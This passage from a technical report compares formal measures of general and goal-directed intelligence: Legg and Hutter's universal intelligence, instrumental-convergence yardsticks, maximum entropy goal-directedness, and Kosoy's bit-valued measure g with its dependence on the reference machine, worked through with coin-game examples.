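Stating the goal does not remove the need for a reference machine. The players in the table face coins of a known kind, but an agent in an unknown world still needs a prior over environments. A dogmatic prior could make a paperclip maximiser expect a world without paperclips if it departs from a particular policy, much as it makes AIXI expect a world without reward.

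### A minimiser, a paperclip maximiser and a specialist

Leike and Hutter call the agent that minimises expected reward AIXI's "twin sister". It gets the lowest possible score but plans as well as AIXI. In the ten-round game with two tables, AIXI tries the right-hand table once and then stays at whichever table is better, for an expected total of $5.60. The minimiser also starts at the right-hand table, because the coins there have an 80% chance of being two-tailed. If it loses, it stays there and never wins anything. If it wins, it has $1 and moves to the left-hand table, where it can expect another $4.50. Its expected total is 0.2 × $5.50 = $1.10, the lowest of any plan. The minimiser learns the same thing from the first round as AIXI, but uses it to choose the worse table. If the utility function is the negative of total reward, the minimiser ranks first.

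The paperclip maximiser is a standard thought experiment about an agent whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. In an environment that rewards staples, it may make paperclips very well and earn no reward. It earns reward only where reward happens to coincide with paperclips or helps to produce them. If it ignores rewards, it scores zero on one of Alexander and Hutter's symmetric reference machines, as does an agent that does nothing. Taking the absolute value of the score would give a high score to an agent that minimises reward, but the paperclip maximiser would still score zero.

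Deep Blue, which is low in the 2007 ranking, would do very well if the utility function were 1 for winning at chess and 0 otherwise. The online article *general intelligence* describes an even narrower specialist, an agent built around one long random string. Its designer publishes the string's hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the string but, if the method is secure, practically impossible to reverse. When someone asks which string has that hash, the agent immediately repeats the one it has stored. No other agent can answer without inspecting this one or tricking it into revealing the string, so it is unbeatable at this goal, even by people, who can work out how to launch space probes.

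### The case for generality

Legg and Hutter can accept a low score for each of these agents. Their informal definition concerns the ability to achieve goals, not an agent's ability to achieve *its* goals. If it concerned only the agent's own goals, a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would succeed almost everywhere and would therefore be extremely intelligent. Legg and Hutter set out to measure generality, and an agent that can achieve only the goals it already has is not general.

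Legg and Hutter found support in psychology. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and Charles Spearman named the factor behind this correlation $g$, for general intelligence. They also quote A. Jensen, who described intelligence as a general factor in all types of performance. They infer that intelligence is not the ability to do any particular task, and that testers can estimate it by measuring many kinds of performance.

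Machines may lack the correlation between abilities that makes a single average informative in people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) expects AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and to make surprising errors even where they are strong. It agrees with Legg and Hutter that general intelligence is the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but denies that it is a unified capacity and rejects linear models of it. Such a system's performance can still be averaged, but if its abilities are very uneven, the average depends more on the weights and is a poor guide to performance on any particular task.

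The defence works well for Deep Blue and the hash specialist, which cannot do much else. It works less well for the reward minimiser. Replacing "minimise" with "maximise" in its definition would turn it into AIXI, whereas no such small change would make Deep Blue a good all-round learner. Because the score depends only on behaviour, a low score can mean either that an agent lacks ability or that it uses its ability for something else. If an agent has a separate component for its goal, an examiner could replace that component with the reward and test the rest, but nobody knows how to do this with a mouse's brain.

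Prediction does not raise the same problem. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that there is only one reality to predict, so very good predictors will make similar predictions. Minds that are very good at steering the world may still steer it toward different outcomes. An examiner can score all predictors against the same facts, but has to decide which outcome counts as success for an agent.

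### Instrumental goals as a common yardstick

Some critics of the fixed reward want a measure that would not penalise a paperclip maximiser for failing to make staples. They propose to call an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, intermediate goals that help with most final goals. The entry *instrumental convergence thesis* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists self-preservation, goal preservation and acquiring resources as the usual examples. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser both need energy and metal, so an examiner could compare how well they obtain these without deciding whether paperclips are better than staples. An agent can fail through bad luck, so the measure concerns what it tends to achieve, and the examiner would still average over many environments, as Legg and Hutter do.

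This measure would probably place the reward minimiser close to AIXI, since knowledge and control help an agent avoid reward as much as get it. Deep Blue would still rank low, because it acquires nothing except wins at chess. The proposal keeps much of the generality that Legg and Hutter wanted without imposing their reward as the goal.

The measure's proponents acknowledge that it may depend on the von Neumann–Morgenstern picture of agency, in which an agent has consistent preferences and maximises expected utility. Instrumental goals are those that help such agents, so the measure may not suit a creature without a stable utility function. It is also not neutral between final goals. An agent that wants to die as fast as possible has no use for resources, and a very impatient one will not invest in them, even if both choose the best available actions. A system can also show great ability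 at some tasks, such as answering a single mathematics question, without gaining any power or energy.

It is also difficult to decide which instrumental goals are convergent. The online article *instrumental convergence* calls a strategy convergent if it is likely to be best for most compactly describable final goals. Whether a goal has a compact description depends on the description language. Kolmogorov complexity would make "compactly describable" precise, but only relative to a reference machine.

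Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, tries to reduce the list to two drives, curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity seeks out situations that the agent predicts badly, so that it can improve its model. Empowerment is the amount of information that a sequence of the agent's actions can carry about a later state:

$$\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n}),$$

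where $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent's sensors register after them, and $I$ measures how much one reveals about the other. If an agent can reliably move to any one of four rooms, its empowerment is two bits. If it is locked in one room and its actions make no difference, its empowerment is zero.

Kapelko assigns six instrumental goals to these drives, including acquiring resources and the absence of interference, which both count as empowerment. But he makes these assignments by inspection, notes that no precise list of instrumental goals exists, and says that his definition of agency has "rather weak formal grounds". An examiner who used empowerment as a measure would also have to choose the sensors and the number of steps. With different sensors, the agent in the locked room might be able to reach many distinguishable states.

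### Goal-directedness as predictability

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much a stated utility function helps to predict an agent's behaviour. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that an observer may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do.

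In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row with cheese at either the left or the right end, each equally likely. The mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each achievable rate of success, find the policy that reaches that rate and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies model agents of every level of competence without assuming anything else about them.
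2. Choose the model policy that best predicts the mouse's actual moves. Here it also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that gives every move the same probability.

With one decision among $n$ options, the result is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbf{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac1n\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(d\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbf{E}[u\mid d,s]},$$

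where $s$ is the situation, $d$ is the decision, and β indicates how strongly the model policy favours options with high utility. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is −0.50 for the best model and −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also have a MEG of 0.69, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. MEG therefore rates expert minimisers as highly as expert maximisers. MacDermott and colleagues mention that policies that do worse than chance could be given a negative sign, but they leave the measure unsigned for simplicity. In the round with two-headed coins, "always guess 2" has a MEG of 1.10 for winning money, and "always guess 1" has 0.41. The losing policy scores lower because there are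 two ways to lose, so someone who assumed it aimed to lose would predict its guess only half the time.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling a utility function or adding a constant to it leaves MEG unchanged, and that MEG is zero if the agent's decisions cannot affect the utility. If nobody knows the utility function, an examiner can search a class of functions and report the highest MEG found.

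They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff by the wind. MEG fell as they made the agent choose more of its moves at random. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best policy's MEG with respect to the actual reward also fell, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. But MEG was still high when they searched over utility functions, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal therefore predicted its moves better.

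MEG measures evidence for a goal, not general ability. If the hash specialist's string has 1,000 bits and only the right string counts as success, the specialist's single answer has a MEG of about 693, a thousand times that of the perfect mouse. MEG can also differ greatly between two almost identical policies. If their first moves take them to different parts of the environment, the same rules may then produce very different behaviour.

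MEG requires a choice of variables instead of a reference machine. The examiner must decide which events are the agent's decisions and which outcomes might be its targets, and must be able to run different policies in the environment. If the targets include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. For example, a policy that always guesses 1 is perfect at guessing 1. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. If the examiner leaves out the agent's real target, MEG may be misleadingly low. The examiner can also exclude contrived goals by penalising complex utility functions, but measuring that complexity by program length requires a reference machine again.

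### Whether a system is an agent at all

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that even whether something is an agent depends on certain choices by an observer, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a separate choice.

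- The boundary around a person with a stick may include the stick or exclude it. For a program with a neural network, it may enclose the whole network or only the last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is optimal.
- A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its action, and a wall falling under a wrecking ball does not. But formal methods for finding the source start from a list of causal variables, and a different list can make an agent appear or disappear.
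- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. Any behaviour at all is optimal for a reward that is always zero. An observer therefore needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It is not adaptive if the observer regards it as one fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input.

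Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work. Their case is therefore weaker than that of Leike and Hutter, who proved how far a change of machine can move the scores. The examples show that observers can disagree about agency while agreeing about what happened, but not that all frames are equally good. A frame in which the rock has a goal predicts nothing beyond what physics already predicts, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might become a principle for choosing frames.

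Legg and Hutter's definition already includes much of such a frame. It sets the agent's boundary where actions go out and observations come in, and the goal is always reward. An examiner who wants to judge a paperclip maximiser by its own goal has to change the definition's choice of goal.

| What is measured | What someone must choose |
|---|---|
| Average reward over all environments | A reference machine |
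| Success at one utility function in an unknown world | The utility function and a prior over environments |
| Progress on instrumental goals | The goals, their relative importance and the environments |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | The decisions, the possible targets and the environment |
| Agency, according to Abel and colleagues | A boundary, causal variables, a test of meaningful goals and a standard of adaptation |

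Several of these choices are easier to inspect than a reference machine, which affects the weights of infinitely many environments. For example, a critic can object that a study of the mouse left out the cat. But results based on different choices are hard to compare, such as the mouse's 0.69 and the hash specialist's 693. Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence takes a utility function as given and gives, in bits, the difficulty of matching a policy's performance on it, but it still relies on program length.

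## Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, measures how well a policy serves a utility function by the share of policies that do at least as well. In the simplest case, an examiner fixes a utility function $u$ and a prior ζ over environments, and then draws whole policies at random from a baseline distribution $B$. The goal-directed intelligence of π is

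$$g(\pi \mid u,\zeta) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'\sim B}\left[\,\mathbf{E}^{\pi'}_{\zeta}[u] \ge \mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\zeta}[u]\,\right],$$

where $\mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\zeta}[u]$ is the utility π can expect if ζ describes the world. If one random policy in $2^{20}$ (about a million) does at least as well as π, then g is 20 bits. Each further halving of that share adds one bit.

Suppose the Two Coins Game runs for ten rounds with two-headed coins, and the baseline guesses 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability in each round. Only one of the 59,049 possible sequences of guesses wins every round, so "always guess 2" has a g of 15.8 bits for the goal of winning money. A policy that guesses wrong once has 11.5 bits, because 21 sequences win at least nine rounds. "Always guess 1" never wins and has 0 bits. If the goal is to lose money, "always guess 1" has 5.8 bits and "always guess 2" has 0 bits. A reward minimiser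 can therefore get full credit for its skill once the examiner specifies its goal.

The value of g depends only on how the policies rank, not on how far apart they are. Doubling every prize leaves g unchanged, and if a utility function has the same value whatever happens, all policies tie and g is 0. A policy that beats all but a millionth of its rivals by one cent gets about 20 bits, the same as one that beats them by a large sum.

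The value of g also depends on the baseline. If the baseline favours simple policies and "always guess 2" has a six-bit program, a random draw produces that policy with probability at least 1/64, so the policy's g is at most 6 bits instead of 15.8. In general, a policy π is itself one of the policies that do at least as well as π, so with such a baseline g cannot exceed K(π), the length of the shortest program for π.

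### Agents that are part of the universe

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel apply the formula to an agent that is a program $G$ running somewhere in the universe. Their hypotheses describe the physical world and the outputs of programs together. To find out whether a universe runs a program on some input, they check whether the universe would look different if the program's output on that input were different. Kosoy gives an example in Filan's interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose $G$, on seeing a red room, would lift either its left or right hand. If a hypothesis predicts a different physical world in each case, it predicts that the agent will see a red room.

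Once the agent has a place in the universe, the prior ζ determines the loss $L(G,\pi,\zeta)$ to expect if the agent follows π. Loss is the opposite of utility, so less is better. Kosoy and Appel allow a hypothesis to contain many probability distributions and count the worst one. Writing $G^*$ for the policy that $G$ actually follows, they define

$$g(G) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi\sim B}\left[\,L(G,\pi,\zeta) \le L(G,G^*,\zeta)\,\right].$$

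This is again the chance that a random policy does at least as well. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* suggests simplicity priors for both $B$ and ζ. The definition does not cover uncomputable agents, so no agent has an infinite g, and AIXI has no obvious counterpart. Kosoy and Appel expect that g can take arbitrarily high finite values, but they leave the proof to future work. Their theory also requires that the loss never fall when the universe runs fewer computations. Death must then be the worst outcome for an agent that cares only about its own experiences. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* presents new definitions without this restriction.

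Kosoy uses the measure in PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a proposal for an AI that works out what its user wants. The AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing, identifies the user among them, and infers the user's utility function from the user's behaviour. It gives each candidate function a probability

$$\Pr[u] \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(u)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim B}[\pi \text{ does at least as well as } G^* \text{ on } u]} \;=\; 2^{\,g(G\mid u)-K(u)}.$$

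A candidate goal's score is the user's intelligence relative to that goal, g, minus the length of the goal's description, both in bits. Suppose a user plays ten rounds with two-headed coins, correctly guessing 2 nine times and guessing wrong once. For the goal of winning money, g is 11.5 bits and the description might take 5, which leaves 6.5. For the goal of making exactly those ten guesses, g is 15.8 bits, but the description might take 14, which leaves 1.8. Winning money is then about 24 times as probable as the other goal.

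With a uniform baseline, the formula fails for long records of behaviour. A person may make more choices in a lifetime than there are bits in a full description of the person's brain. The goal "act exactly as this brain would" then accounts for more bits than its description takes, and the surplus grows with every choice. A baseline that favours simple policies prevents this, because g can then be no greater than the complexity of the person's policy, which is roughly the complexity of the contrived goal.

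The formula may still assign a person a cruder goal than they would endorse. If someone's actions serve a simple chemical measure of happiness about as well as they serve a richer idea of a good life, the formula selects the chemical measure because its description is shorter. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) renames the proposal Physicalist Superimitation and presents it as a hypothesised protocol.

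### When nobody states the goal

Kosoy's general definition is for an observer who sees only the policy. It is not enough to require that the policy be optimal for some goal and some beliefs, because every policy meets that condition. A utility function can reward exactly what the policy does, and a dogmatic prior can make any departure from it look disastrous. Kosoy therefore lets the observer choose both but subtracts their complexity. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function $u$ and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ with $\mathbf{E}^{\pi'}_{\zeta}[u] \ge \mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\zeta}[u]$ satisfies

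$$K(\pi') \;\ge\; K(u) + D(\xi\,\|\,\zeta) + g.$$

- $K(\pi')$ is the complexity of a policy that does at least as well. The inequality has to hold for all such policies, so the simplest one sets the limit.
- $K(u)$ is the charge for the goal, the length of the shortest program that computes the utility function.
- $D(\xi\,\|\,\zeta)$ is the charge for the beliefs. The universal mixture ξ is free, and other priors cost more the further they are from it. If ξ and ζ average the same environments with weights $w_i$ and $v_i$, the charge is $\sum_i w_i \log_2 (w_i/v_i)$. There may be several ways to write the two priors as such averages, and Kosoy takes the one that gives the smallest sum.

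If the simplest policy that does as well takes 300 bits to describe, the goal takes 40 and the beliefs take 10, then g is at least 250 bits. It would be higher if there were a better explanation of the same behaviour.

Kosoy considers this essentially the same as the first formula when the goal and the prior are fixed. The two can differ if many policies do equally well. Suppose a million policies of 30 bits each reach some standard and no simpler policy does. The shortest such program is 30 bits long, but the chance of drawing one of the million is about $2^{-10}$, so the first formula gives only 10 bits.

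The policy "do nothing" scores low under any explanation. A policy does at least as well as itself, so π′ can be π, and the inequality becomes $K(\pi) \ge K(u) + D(\xi\,\|\,\zeta) + g$. Neither $K(u)$ nor $D(\xi\,\|\,\zeta)$ can be negative, so $g$ is at most $K(\pi)$. If "do nothing" has a five-bit program, its $g$ is at most 5 bits, whatever goals or beliefs the observer uses to explain it. The policy "always guess 1" is limited in the same way.

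A complicated policy can still score low. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 moves by playing back a record of 1,000 coin tosses. The record almost certainly has no shorter description, so any policy that makes the same moves takes about 1,000 bits to describe. The observer could say the agent's goal is to make exactly these moves, but that goal contains the record and also takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so g is about zero. This is Kosoy's answer to the objection that one can always invent a reward for whatever an agent does.

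### Counting the computation

Kosoy at first thought that program length alone could not support the definition. If a program can compute both $u$ and ζ, a slightly longer one can search for the best policy, so even the best policy is hardly more complex than the goal and the beliefs. She later corrected this view. The universal mixture of computable environments is itself uncomputable, so no program can simply search for the best policy under it. A policy has an infinite g if no computable policy matches its expected utility for some $u$ and ζ with finite penalties. On an ordinary reference machine, AIXI has an infinite g, with total reward as its utility function. Lookup tables can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's reward, so an infinite g does not imply a large advantage over computable policies.

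Kosoy also defines a version that accounts for computing resources by replacing program length with a weighted sum of five quantities: the length of the program that builds the agent, the time and memory that program needs, and the time and memory the finished agent needs to act. In a modern system, building the agent would correspond to training. The sum uses the logarithms of the times, so a search through $2^n$ possibilities adds about as much to the sum as storing an $n$-bit answer.

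The difference matters for a specialist that knows a string whose hash begins with 100 zeros. The goal has a short description and is easy to check, but finding such a string takes about $2^{100}$ attempts. If only program length counts, a short program can try one string after another until it succeeds, so the specialist's g is close to 0. If each doubling of the search time adds one bit to a program's complexity, the search adds about 100 bits, and the specialist's g is about 100 minus the complexity of the goal. Counting time would also raise Deep Blue's g, since a short program with unlimited time could play perfect chess by examining every line of play.

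### What a different reference machine changes

Kosoy claims that changing the reference machine shifts g by at most a constant, although such a change can make AIXI repeat one action forever. She gives no proof, so the check that follows was done for this report.

The claim holds for the first formula if $u$ and ζ do not depend on the machine. The expected utilities and the set of policies that do at least as well as π then stay the same, and only the baseline changes. If complexities differ by at most $c$ bits between machines, each policy's probability changes by a factor of at most $2^c$, and so does the probability of the whole set. Therefore g changes by at most $c$ bits.

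Suppose $c$ is 5. If two policies have a $g$ of 100 and 60 bits on one machine, the first has between 95 and 105 on the other machine and the second has between 55 and 65, so the first still ranks higher. If they have 3 and 6 bits instead, the first may have anything from 0 to 8 and the second anything from 1 to 11, so their order may reverse. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the gap is more than 10 bits.

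Changing the reference machine also shifts the logarithm of the universal intelligence score by at most $c$ bits, but that score has a ceiling. Scores of 0.5 and 0.25 are only one bit apart, and no agent can score far above one that scores 0.5. Kosoy's measure has no ceiling, so the gaps between policies can exceed the constant. With a constant of 800 bits, though, the gaps would have to be very large, and a g of 100 would mean little.

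Machine dependence returns if the fixed prior ζ is a universal mixture, because changing the machine then also changes the expected utilities. In the three-round game with two tables, always staying left is the best policy on the machine that makes two heads 20% likely. If random policies choose each table by coin toss, only one in eight always stays left, so this policy has a g of 3 bits. On the machine that makes two heads 80% likely, every other policy earns more, so staying left has a g of 0.

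A dogmatic prior widens the gap. In the ten-round game, a trap for leaving the left table makes staying left the single best plan, with a g of 10 bits. On the machine that makes two heads 80% likely, the same plan has a g of almost 0. Each further round adds about a bit to the difference while the two machines stay the same, so no constant can limit it. The simplicity prior that Kosoy and Appel suggest for ζ exposes their measure to this problem.

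The general definition does not fix a universal prior, but it adds a penalty for beliefs. The table shows how much each part can change when $u$ and ζ stay the same.

| Part of the definition | Effect of a new machine |
|---|---|
| Expected utilities | None |
| $K(\pi')$ | At most $c$ bits |
| $K(u)$ | At most $c$ bits |
| $D(\xi\,\Vert\,\zeta)$ | Possibly far more than $c$ bits |

The last entry breaks the simple argument for Kosoy's claim. Suppose the environments that begin with a red light have a total weight of 1/1024 in ξ on the first machine, and ζ gives them only $2^{-1010}$. The logarithm of the ratio is 1,000, but it is multiplied by 1/1024, so the charge is about 1 bit. If the second machine gives these environments half of the total weight, the charge rises to about 504 bits, even though the weights of these environments and of the rest have changed by factors of at most 512,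 or 9 bits.

This shows that the invariance theorem alone does not prove the claim. The claim could still be true, because the observer can choose a different prior on the second machine. Two related claims do hold. A policy with infinite g must be uncomputable, since g is at most K(π). The policies with infinite g are also the same on every machine, because changing the machine can greatly increase the penalty for ζ but cannot make a finite penalty infinite.

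### A dogmatic prior for seven bits

Kosoy intended the penalty on beliefs to exclude dogmatic priors. Its success depends on the order of ξ and ζ in the divergence. The following calculation is this report's, not Kosoy's.

Take the agent that plays back 1,000 coin tosses. Let the utility be the reward in round 1,000, a goal that might take 20 bits to describe. Let ρ be an environment that pays 1 in that round if all the agent's moves have matched the record, and otherwise pays nothing. The observer credits the agent with the prior

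$$\zeta = \tfrac{1}{128}\,\xi + \tfrac{127}{128}\,\rho.$$

1. The agent expects at least 127/128. A policy that would depart from the record in ρ expects at most 1/128.
2. Any policy that does as well must therefore reproduce the record, which takes about 1,000 bits.
3. As an average of ξ and ρ, the universal mixture has weights 1 and 0, and ζ has weights 1/128 and 127/128. The divergence is at most $1 \times \log_2 128 + 0 = 7$ bits.
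4. This leaves a g of about 1,000 − 20 − 7 = 973 bits.

As written, the definition lets an observer use a dogmatic prior with almost no penalty. The penalty for including the record is about 1,000 bits in the utility function but only 7 in the prior. With ζ and ξ in this order, the penalty for the prior is high only if ζ nearly rules out something to which ξ gives substantial weight. A dogmatic prior rules nothing out, since it keeps 1/128 of its weight on the old mixture. The penalty does not depend on how complicated ρ is, so a meaningless record adds nearly as many bits to the score as it contains. The limit on "do nothing" still applies because it holds for every prior.

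Reversing the order to $D(\zeta\,\|\,\xi)$ would repair the argument about reference machines, because changing the machine would change that penalty by at most $c$ bits, but it would not exclude the trap. If ζ puts a share $p$ of its weight on ρ and the rest on ξ, the reversed penalty is at most $p$ times the complexity of ρ. A share of 51% is enough to make the record the best policy, and the penalty is then at most about 510 bits, which still leaves a g of about 470. Penalizing the length of the shortest program that generates ζ would work better here, because that program would have to contain the record.

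Kosoy and Appel's later definition takes the prior as given, so it has no divergence term. An observer can therefore no longer invent a trap to make a policy look more intelligent, but someone has to specify the prior.

### Chance and the recovery of goals

Kosoy conjectures that chance is unlikely to produce intelligence. She thinks one can prove that, for any computable random process that generates policies, high values of g become arbitrarily rare. A stronger version of the conjecture is that the average g is at most proportional to the complexity of the process.

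A similar result holds for the first formula. By definition, policies with a g of at least 50 bits make up at most $2^{-50}$ of the baseline. If the baseline favours simple processes, a process with a 30-bit program contributes at least $2^{-30}$ of it. The probability that such a process produces a policy with a g of at least 50 bits is therefore at most $2^{-20}$.

The conjecture fails for the general definition as written. Tossing coins is a very simple process, yet almost every record of 1,000 tosses would get a g of roughly 970 bits, and longer records would get more. The conjecture may hold with a better penalty for beliefs.

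Another conjecture concerns inferring goals from behaviour. Stuart Armstrong, another AI alignment researcher, argues that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. Kosoy conjectures that a highly intelligent policy nearly fixes its utility function and prior. Suppose that $(u,\zeta)$ and $(\tilde u,\tilde\zeta)$ each explain a policy with a g above some high threshold. Her formal statement is that a policy optimal for the second pair would also be within ε of the best possible result for the first:

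$$\mathbf{E}^{\tilde\pi^*}_{\zeta}[u] \;\ge\; \mathbf{E}^{\pi^*}_{\zeta}[u] - \varepsilon.$$

Here $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi^*$ are optimal policies for the two pairs, and the threshold may depend on $u$, ζ and ε. The statement would not identify a single utility function, since different functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replies that an assistant does not need to know the exact function, only to behave in a way that serves that function well. She now thinks the formal statement is false as written, though another version might be true.

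Such a result would help PreDCA, which has to infer people's preferences from their imperfect behaviour. Kosoy suspects that a utility function becomes somewhat ambiguous when g is finite, as it is for people. She suggests that an AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by a risk-averse rule.
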